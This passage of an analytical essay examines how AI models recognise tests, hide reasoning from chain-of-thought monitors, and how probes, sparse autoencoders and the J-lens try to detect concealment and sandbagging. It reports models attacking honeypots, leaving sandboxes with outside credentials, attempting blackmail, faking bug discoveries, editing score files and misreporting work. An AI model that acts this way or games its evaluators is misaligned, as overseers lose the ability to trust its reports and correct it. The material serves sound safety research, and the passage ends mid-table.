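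### When a pass counts as evidence

A pass is strong evidence against concealment only if a concealing model would probably have failed. One of OpenAI's main alignment results for Astra shows how much the strength of such evidence depends on the alternative explanation being considered. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the prize as bait, known as a honeypot, in a part of the test machinery that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

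Zero attacks would have been close to impossible if Astra had kept Sol's habit of cheating when stuck, so the result is excellent evidence that Astra has lost the habit, at least on tasks like these. But it is almost no evidence against the possibility that Astra is a concealing model that recognised the bait, because such a model would also have left it alone. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and probably easy to recognise, and points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs.

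The objection is only partly right. OpenAI reports that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed, and it still attacked more than half the time, though not necessarily in the same runs. So recognising a test doesn't automatically make a model behave. But Astra may have recognised the bait without writing that down. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its caveats to say that a clean record here doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

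OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

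A system can pass a test by recognising it without having anything like a mind. Karnofsky gives an example on Cold Takes. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found Volkswagen engines that switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the problem by testing cars on the road and figuring out how the device that falsified the readings worked. For AI, interpretability would be the equivalent of taking the device apart, and the equivalent of the road test is a test that the model can't distinguish from real use. How close testers can get to such a test depends on how much the model can detect.

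### Measuring evaluation awareness

Models were noticing tests by 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, during an information-retrieval test, spontaneously reasoned that somebody was testing it. When researchers later showed transcripts of alignment tests to Claude Sonnet 3.7, it often identified the tests' precise purpose.

A model can recognise a test internally, say so, and change its behaviour as a result, but each of these can happen without the next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured the three separately in six models with public weights, and found that all six distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones. Behavioural testers can observe only what a model says and does.

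Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model flag passages in its chains of thought that express suspicion of a test, then reporting the share of runs with a flag. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This suggests that training can increase awareness without anyone intending it, but one run isn't enough to estimate the typical size of the increase. During Astra's training, OpenAI tracked a broader category that covered any written reasoning about how the model would be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found only a slight increase, which varied between datasets.

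The Astra system card contains the most detailed recent figures:

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Real coding work inside OpenAI | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation of that work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of that work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
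| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Astra's awareness rate is about five times as high in the last row as in the simulated coding work, so an awareness rate means little unless the test is named. The newer model has the higher rate in both settings that allow a comparison.

Anthropic's models show the same tendency, though most of the available statements only compare models with one another. In June 2026 Anthropic said that stated awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes the company as expecting the problem to grow as models become more capable.

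Counting a model's statements that it is being tested is a crude way to measure how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that such statements rose by about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and a change in how the model phrased them than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

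A model can also mention being tested less often without recognising tests less often. Opus 4.6 scored better than Opus 4.5 on the verbal measure, but Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. For Opus 4.8, two methods showed changes in opposite directions, as *Claude Opus 4.8* notes, and Anthropic trusted the one that showed an increase. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness. It adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the tested model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

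The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic judged that this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" in Opus 4.8, but the company's sandbox tests are harder to interpret. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also the most suspicious of the three, so it may have learned to respect the boundary or to recognise the test. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and scored nearly as well, at 3.3%, which makes recognition less likely to explain the whole improvement, unless Opus 5.5 recognised the test without saying so.

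Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports that in the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked forbidden targets only after correctly recognising that they were simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published. But a model's belief that its targets are simulated is only limited reassurance, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then went beyond their assignment.

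### Isolation against realism

A deployed agent works with live websites, other people's data and colleagues who reply. A sealed sandbox has to leave these out or imitate them, and each omission or unconvincing imitation is a clue that the model is being tested. Tighter containment therefore makes a test safer to run, but often also makes it easier for the model to detect.

The conflict is much worse for some tasks than for others. If an agent has to repair a program using only the files on its own machine, cutting the network changes little that it would encounter. But an agent that has to find a person online or break into a company's servers will quickly reach the sandbox's limits. Most of the tests that need strong containment are of this second kind.

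The standard reply is to build better replicas. OpenAI, for example, replaced the live web in its training with a stored collection of web pages, but the best published evidence on realism concerns coding. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed, restored the workspace, and had Astra produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the outside tools and could run code in the restored workspace to make its replies accurate. A monitor then rated Astra's actions.

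To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol the original record and the simulated one and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. A perfect replica would be picked 50% of the time and an obvious fake close to 0%, so the simulation was good, judging by Sol's answers. OpenAI also found that written reasoning about grading was almost equally common in simulated and real work.

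The awareness figures are less encouraging. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra stated that it might be in a test, more than twelve times the rate in the original work. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because a mixture of models produced the original work, so the gap partly reflects a change of model. That is fair, but Sol's performance as a judge isn't conclusive either, because Astra is more capable and may notice things that Sol misses. Astra's rate of stated awareness in real work would help most, and OpenAI could collect it, since it now monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools.

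The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, a level that includes deleting someone's stored data without asking. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% across all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unvoiced suspicion might.

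The monitor never found an action that belonged to a broader misaligned plan. By the same 3/n rule that applies to failed escape attempts, this rules out rates above roughly one in 18,000 tasks, provided that the tasks were independent and the monitor would have recognised such a plan, neither of which is certain. The simulation also replaced only the final turn of each conversation, so a plan that takes an agent several days would probably not show up. Good results on coding inside one company are also weak evidence about whether a browsing agent would be fooled by stored web pages.

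Behaviour outside containment can still be more persuasive evidence than a test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This suggests that records of real, low-stakes use are worth considering alongside contained tests, though it does not justify running poorly contained ones.

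### The written chain of thought

A model produces its chain of thought word by word, like any other output, and can in principle write anything there. Testers nevertheless read it as evidence of the model's reasoning, and it often is. An action alone may not reveal whether a poor result was an honest failure or sandbagging, but a line of written reasoning may. I would class the chain of thought as unusually informative behaviour.

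OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that a monitor is less likely to detect its misbehaviour. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there.

OpenAI tested how well a second model, the monitor, could answer questions about what Astra had done during tasks, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both. Its score combined how many real cases it caught with how many innocent ones it cleared. The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths when it saw only the chain of thought, and also when it saw both. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions.

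Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. But length didn't explain all of the decline. On a set of health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, Astra gave a justification in its written reasoning that looked independent of the opinion.

OpenAI also tested whether models could control their chain of thought by telling them to follow arbitrary rules in it, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of similar length, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

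OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so a plan that needs long written reasoning should still leave traces. But Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning, so fewer plans would leave such traces. Most of the worrying results come from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Without such instructions, Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2 are similar. Denar.mk quotes the company as saying that the model is better at covert action than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when overseers can't see its reasoning, but that its absolute performance remains low.

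The verbal measure of evaluation awareness also depends on the chain of thought, so a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention that it suspects a test. The rise in Astra's rate from 41.1% to 50.6% at maximum effort may partly reflect longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to mention it. Mowshowitz predicts that future Claude Opus models will become better at spotting tests but mention it less, in part because recognition will no longer take deliberate thought. If he is right, the rate of stated awareness could fall even as models recognise tests more often. OpenAI is now investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitors that work on activations.

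## What inspecting a model's internals reveals

When a model can control what it writes, testers who read its output see a record that the model has partly shaped. Its activations are harder for the model to control, because it has to compute with these internal numbers to produce any answer. But testers still need a way to find out what the activations represent.

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most interpretability methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, so the more strongly a model represents the concept, the further its vector extends in that direction. The assumption works often enough to be useful, though nobody has shown that models store every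 concept this way.

### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest method is a linear probe. Researchers run the model over examples with two kinds of label, save the activations from one layer, and fit a formula that separates the labels:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is the direction that best separates the examples, and b is a constant. The formula gives each token of new text a score, and researchers compare the average or highest score with a threshold. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built deception probes this way, using a method similar to the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had developed for detecting strategic deception. They told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained the probe to tell the two instructions apart. A high score therefore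 means that an activation resembles those of a model told to act dishonestly, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the model is deceiving anyone.

A probe finds only what its builders had examples of. Sparse autoencoders can turn up concepts that nobody specified beforehand. An autoencoder is a network that learns to re-express its input in another form and then rebuild it. The sparse kind rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

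h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d are the dictionary features, and for any one token nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest, so the name is a guess. Anthropic uses features to compare versions of a model during training, and inspects the features whose strength changed most. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this comparison found a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, it found nothing especially worrying, and features about AI in science fiction had become weaker on tests of agent misbehaviour.

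Other tools turn activations into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They ran a model over a thousand prompts and calculated how a small change in the vector at a given layer would change the vectors at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. The average of these effects is a matrix J for that layer. To read an activation, they calculate

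word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where "norm" is a rescaling step and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to convert its last vector into scores for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation disposes the model to say in general, whatever the current text happens to be about.

In one example, a user says they took 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, or 8,000 in a second version, and that the pain is gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, the top words read from its internals were "safely" and "safe" for the ordinary dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these internal contents to the thoughts people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the unnoticed brain activity that adjusts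 their posture.

Anthropic also uses tools that describe an activation in sentences, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. A second model then judges whether the descriptions mention, for example, being tested. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they can be wrong, and so can the second model's judgement.

All of these methods find correlations. To learn whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs, and a negative multiple inhibits the concept. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

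h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length one. Anthropic often gets v by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. One of its pairs says that the Assistant is an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or simply that it is having a conversation. Any disturbance can change a model's behaviour, so Anthropic also steers with directions that should be irrelevant, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

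### How much of the model has to run

All the methods above require running the model. Probes and dictionaries are built from its activations, and the J-lens requires running it on a thousand prompts. If researchers could recognise a concealing model from its weights alone, they would face no danger from its behaviour, because they would not have to run it.

| Method | Weights alone | Fixed text, no tools | While the model acts |
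|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary features | Only to trace features already learned | Yes | Yes |
| J-lens | Only to trace directions already found | Yes | Yes |
| Activation-to-text tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering and ablation | No | Effects on the next words | Effects on actions |

The tracing in the table comes closest to pure inspection of weights. The J-lens study calculated how strongly individual parts of the network pass on the directions it had found. In the middle layers, the next block of the network amplified J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, specialised in relaying them. These results help explain how the model shares information internally, but a model that conceals its aims could share information in the same way as an honest one. The claim that inspection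 avoids danger is therefore strongest for inspection of weights alone, from which testers can currently learn the least about a model's aims.

Most published results come from running the model on fixed text. Researchers record the model's activations as it reads a passage, and they can discard any output. The model has no tools and no opportunity to act. This work is easy to do on an airgapped machine because it doesn't require a live website or a second computer. Researchers can also recover the activations from an earlier session by feeding a saved transcript back into the model, but someone has to have run the agent to produce that transcript.

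Using fixed text doesn't eliminate evaluation awareness. One widely used test puts a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read this scenario, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readings early in the prompt. By the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the readings also included "leverage" and "threatening". Researchers could see that the model had noticed an opportunity for blackmail and doubted whether the situation was real, but they still had to let it respond to find out what it would do.

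Reading a model's activations while it acts requires the same containment as a behavioural test, and also allows live monitoring. Steering those activations can require more containment, because an experiment that removes a model's suspicion that it is being tested may also remove a restraint on its behaviour.

### An audit with decoys

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing games are closer to a real inspection than most interpretability experiments, because the auditors didn't know the answers. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models. Two simulated sandbagging by scoring below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of these had acquired odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then tried to identify the underperformers. An earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues had no decoys of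 this kind, so the institute's version is better at revealing false alarms.

To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model and no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was sandbagging. They also had to give evidence that a referee found clear. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The only model they declared fit for deployment was the sandbagging model they had missed.

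Taken at face value, the audit's results imply that a flag was one bit of evidence that a model was innocent. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and the scoring rules encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. Still, the audit went badly even though it was thorough and the auditors knew the field.

Most of the auditors' mistakes came from relying on behavioural evidence. The harmless models' habits looked suspicious in transcripts, and prompts that raised scores often worked as well on harmless models as on underperformers. One of the accused models was a copy of the small model the auditors used as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. They expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary errors as deliberate.

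The probes did better. On the underperformer that the auditors cleared, deception scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The auditors discounted these scores because they weren't sure what the probe had learned to detect. Their worry was reasonable, since double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on one harmless model and on the other underperformer. A second harmless model looked suspicious when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

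The probe on the other underperforming model was useless, and the auditors discovered this themselves. They instructed the model to do progressively worse on purpose and checked whether the probe's deception score rose. It didn't, so they ignored the probe rather than treat a low score as evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. The check requires only a model that follows instructions, but a probe that passes it could still miss sandbagging that nobody requested.

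After the game, the researchers looked at methods that the auditors hadn't used. Dictionary features in the two underperformers included some related to hedging and programming errors, which might have aroused suspicion. But in the original, unaltered model, the most active feature on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw that might well have accused it of sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved the underperformers' scores, in theory because it disrupts whatever is holding them back. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged about 1.09 times the normal score, compared with 1.04 elsewhere. That difference is too small to show reliably whether a particular model is sandbagging.

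The most effective use of internal access was to train the models further. In the second phase, which added 80 person-hours, the auditors could train each model on a correct worked example from the test. This exposed the underperformer they had missed and led them to clear one harmless model. But they lost confidence in their earlier, correct accusation of the other underperformer and finished with two of the five models classified correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on that model's weak task, where it later raised performance by about 35 percentage points. A single example was enough to restore full performance in both underperformers.

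Harmless models sometimes improved by ten points too, so training was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. Removing it may be enough for a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is, because that doesn't require settling whether the model was holding back on purpose. The result might not carry over to models that sandbag for reasons of their own, since these could resist the training. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be unusually easy to unlock.

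The games can't supply the detection rates needed to calculate the strength of the evidence. They involved ten models, counting a trial game, and one team of auditors. Both final underperformers came from the same original model. Researchers had trained them directly to do worse, so there may have been no representation of deception for a probe to find. A model that underperforms as part of a plan might have such a representation, which could make it easier to detect, but it might be harder to detect if it can adapt to the audit.

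### Words that appear beside a hidden aim

The J-lens gave cleaner results on models with planted aims, but in easier conditions. One of these models came from the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, which compared teams with and without access to the model's internals. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model exploited these biases and hid this from users.

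*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readings from the start of the model's replies to ordinary prompts, including one that just asked for 17 times 23. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words in the middle layers on all three kinds of prompt tested. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted aim. So the J-lens detected a trace of the aim even when the conversation gave the model no reason to act on it.

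But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen "reward" and "bias" mixed in with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", at many positions and in many layers, and would have had to decide that they were significant. Among so many words, some will look sinister by chance. The institute's auditors had this problem with transcripts, and there's no obvious reason why it wouldn't also arise with lists of words.

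A second experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on documents describing such cheating, then let it practise on coding problems, then gave it safety training. The J-lens researchers applied the lens to the model after each stage, using 40 ordinary coding requests, and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the readout at the start of the reply. A clean version of the model showed essentially none. The versions trained on the documents showed many, and safety training reduced the number without eliminating them.

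The words were already common when the model had been trained only on the documents, before it had practised any cheating. The researchers treat this as an early signature of misalignment. But the documents may also have taught the model to associate coding with fraud, so a high count could reflect what the model had read as much as what it intended to do. Comparing the counts with how much each version actually cheats, request by request, would help distinguish these explanations.

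Internal readings can already help explain visible misbehaviour. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in some code, inserted one, and decided to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared as it began to describe the insertion. In another case, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system they measured, and the reading was "manipulation". The transcripts show that the work was false, and the readings are evidence that the model internally represented it as false at the time, which makes an honest mistake less likely. Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internals similarly indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it took them.

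The J-lens can also detect a conflict that doesn't appear in the model's output. Researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answers by choosing the option it had said it didn't prefer, on questions such as whether to put animal welfare above cheap food. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readings just after the forced choice, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that choice.

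### Removing the suspicion of a test

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, suppressing the suspicion should make it behave worse. A J-lens experiment tested this on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario by ablating the middle-layer directions for words such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark" that had appeared in the readings. Over six versions of the scenario with 30 runs each, the share of runs where the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%.

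Zero cases in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise, although runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. The model's suspicion had hidden a tendency from the ordinary test. But suspicion wasn't the main reason for its good behaviour, because the model still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, citing ethics in its reasoning.

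Anthropic includes experiments of this kind in its system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company inhibited directions related to being tested and repeated its behavioural tests. It steered about as strongly as it could without garbling the models' output.

On Opus 4.6, the direction contrasting a test with a conversation had a much larger effect than the other directions, including the irrelevant ones. Inhibiting it moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. It had smaller effects on unprompted deception and self-preservation. The steered model behaved worse than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

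Anthropic points out two possible explanations for this result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse attempts. In that case, it would be just as suspicious of real attempts, and the steering disabled a working defence. A developer could try to tell which explanation is right by inhibiting the same direction on misuse attempts from real use. If the model became more cooperative there too, the direction would probably represent a more general wariness.

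In the blackmail scenario and two similar tests, Opus 4.6 stayed near zero misbehaviour even with the steering, an apparently better result than Sonnet 4.5's. To check how much evaluation awareness remained, Anthropic applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each run of the blackmail scenario and counted the run as aware if any of the oracle's descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, which remained fairly common. Opus 4.6 may therefore still have partly recognised the test when it behaved well.

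The oracle's absolute rates are hard to interpret because one mention of a test across 50 tokens was enough to flag a run. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on just 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of runs by a model with no awareness of being tested. The drop under steering is better evidence than either rate alone.

Later cards have mostly reported limited effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, the web summary of Anthropic's findings, steering Claude Mythos Preview against evaluation awareness again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported generally limited changes in behaviour for Mythos 5. These findings give some reassurance that the models don't behave well in tests just because they recognise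 them, but only to the extent that steering removes the awareness that affects their behaviour.

Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 against grader awareness, the model's representation that something will score its work. On coding tasks, this reduced habits such as flagging trivial decisions as judgement calls and announcing that it was following instructions. The model then earned less reward, which suggests the habits had been aimed at the grader. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. These representations were much less common in real coding work inside the company than in training.

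For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being tested with probes, with a natural language autoencoder, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. Each method could distinguish tests from real use overall, and each gave the most suspicious-looking scenarios the highest scores. But the methods agreed only weakly. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for genuine work, while the other two methods found markedly more awareness. A developer using only the probes would have concluded that these tests were realistic.

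Asking the model whether it is being tested may overstate its awareness, because the question can prompt it to work out the answer. The autoencoder also gave high readings, but the question can't explain those because they used activations from before it was asked. Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some of them are noisy or flawed. Until somebody explains the disagreement, a low reading from one method is weak evidence that a test is realistic.

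### The case against relying on interpretability

Tools for reading a model's internals can mislead, just as its outputs can, even if the model makes no effort to interfere with them. Many people in AI safety have argued that only interpretability can reliably detect a deceptive model, because such a model could fake its outputs perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind work on deception detectors, once believed a version of this. In 2025 he argued against it because it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability.

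One source of error is superposition. Networks seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a reading of one picks up traces of others. Dictionaries also rebuild activations imperfectly, and what they leave out might be important. Nanda doesn't think further progress of the usual kind will remove these problems. More generally, he doubts that anyone can become highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across situations they can't predict. He is also pessimistic about behavioural methods, and expects neither these nor interpretability to be highly reliable for a superintelligent AI without a breakthrough, though he leaves open that large numbers of AI researchers might produce one.

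Suppose a developer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is concealing something and wants a clean reading from a detector to lower it to 0.1%. If the detector falsely flags 2% of models that aren't concealing anything, it would have to catch about 98% of those that are. To establish that rate at 95% confidence, the developer would need to see the detector catch every one of about 160 models known to be concealing something, and no such collection of models exists.

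But a detector can be worth using long before it is that good. A probe that catches most models concealing something and rarely raises false alarms provides useful evidence, particularly when it fails for different reasons from the behavioural tests used alongside it. Nanda agrees and concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards. He would probably start by monitoring the chain of thought, where progress looked easier at the time. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way somewhat weakens the case for that preference, since interpretability becomes relatively more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative.

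Potts (2025), an enthusiast for the field, reaches a similar position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He rejects the idea that neural networks are beyond understanding, because people built them and can examine every part, which biologists cannot do with a cell. But he cannot point to a clear safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find or fix the cause. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and use internal analysis to support them until behavioural tests began to fail.

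The experiments of 2026 partly answer him. The ablation on Sonnet 4.5 exposed a tendency to blackmail that 180 ordinary runs had missed, and the readings from Opus 4.6 helped to explain misbehaviour that was already visible. Nobody has yet used these methods to catch a dangerous model that had passed behavioural tests and wasn't deliberately built as a test case. The methods may not work well enough, or there may have been no such model to catch.

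### When a search finds nothing

Anthropic also looked for grader awareness in Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders but could not measure it. Probes and the natural language autoencoder detected it in the same kinds of task, so the method was at fault. Anthropic suspects that either the sparse autoencoders lacked the right features or its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate, but it doesn't know which. With only sparse autoencoders, it would have missed a representation that affects the model's behaviour.

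The logit lens, an older method related to the J-lens, failed in a similar way. It reads middle layers as if they used the same coding as the final layer. On the model that exploited reward models, it produced neither "reward" nor "bias" at the positions where the J-lens produced both.

The J-lens also has known gaps. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The directions it identifies account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When researchers removed those directions from Sonnet 4.5, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The researchers acknowledge that a harmful habit as automatic as those tasks might not show up in the readings at all. Testers can also miss a signal by choosing the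 wrong text. The model that had learned to cheat on code showed no sign of it on prompts about other subjects.

The weight of a clean result depends on coverage, the probability that the method would have found the thing if it were there. If a method has no false alarms, a clean reading multiplies the odds of concealment by

1 − coverage

With 80% coverage, the odds fall to a fifth of their previous value, and with 20% coverage they fall only to four fifths. When testers don't know the coverage, they have to use its average over the values they consider plausible.

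As with behavioural tests, repeated passes may not be independent evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method can't detect a certain kind of concealment at all, because the model stores it in a form the method can't read. A concealing model would then have at least a 50% chance of passing every reading, however many the testers took. Clean readings could therefore at most halve the odds that the model is concealing something, which would lower a 5% suspicion to about 2.6%.

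The *Evaluation Awareness* summary reports that internal measures found awareness of being tested in about 29% of the audit scenarios for Mythos Preview, and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. That is true only to the extent that the measures catch most of the awareness, a condition that is easy to overlook. For Mythos 5, different measures applied to the same transcripts gave different estimates of how much awareness there was.

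Testers can better estimate a method's coverage by planting something and checking whether the method finds it, as the institute's auditors did when they told a model to underperform. The J-lens results on models with planted aims serve the same purpose. Each success is evidence that the method would find similar things. Researchers still don't know how similar a real hidden aim would be to the planted ones, and they can't learn this from an inspection that finds nothing.

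## Whether inspection can replace running the model

If an inspection that finds no problems is only weak evidence of safety, developers might do better to run the model and focus on making the run safe. Peter Park argued for roughly this in *The limited upside of interpretability* (November 2022). He criticized fine-grained interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by tracing how its small parts work together. He thinks the systems themselves, and not just immature tools, make this difficult.

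### Park's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will probably come from deep learning, and large neural networks resemble biological systems more than conventional software.
2. A living thing and its environment often form a computationally irreducible system, and an advanced model and its environment plausibly will too.
3. The most efficient way to predict what an agent in such a system will do is to run it in that exact environment.
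4. Reading the fine detail of its internals will therefore probably be too slow to supply the predictions that safety requires.

Park concludes that the most useful safety plans will make experiments on advanced models less dangerous. He compares these plans to biosafety level 4 laboratories, where virologists study the most dangerous viruses, with airgaps and sandboxes taking the place of sealed rooms.

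A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without going through the steps in between. Park takes the definition from a paper by Beckage and colleagues on the limits of prediction in ecology. They contrast ecosystems with the solar system, where astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead.

For an irreducible system, Park points to a cellular automaton called code 1599, from Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*. It is a row of cells that each hold 0, 1 or 2. To get the next row, add each cell's value to the values of its two neighbours and look up the sum:

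| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
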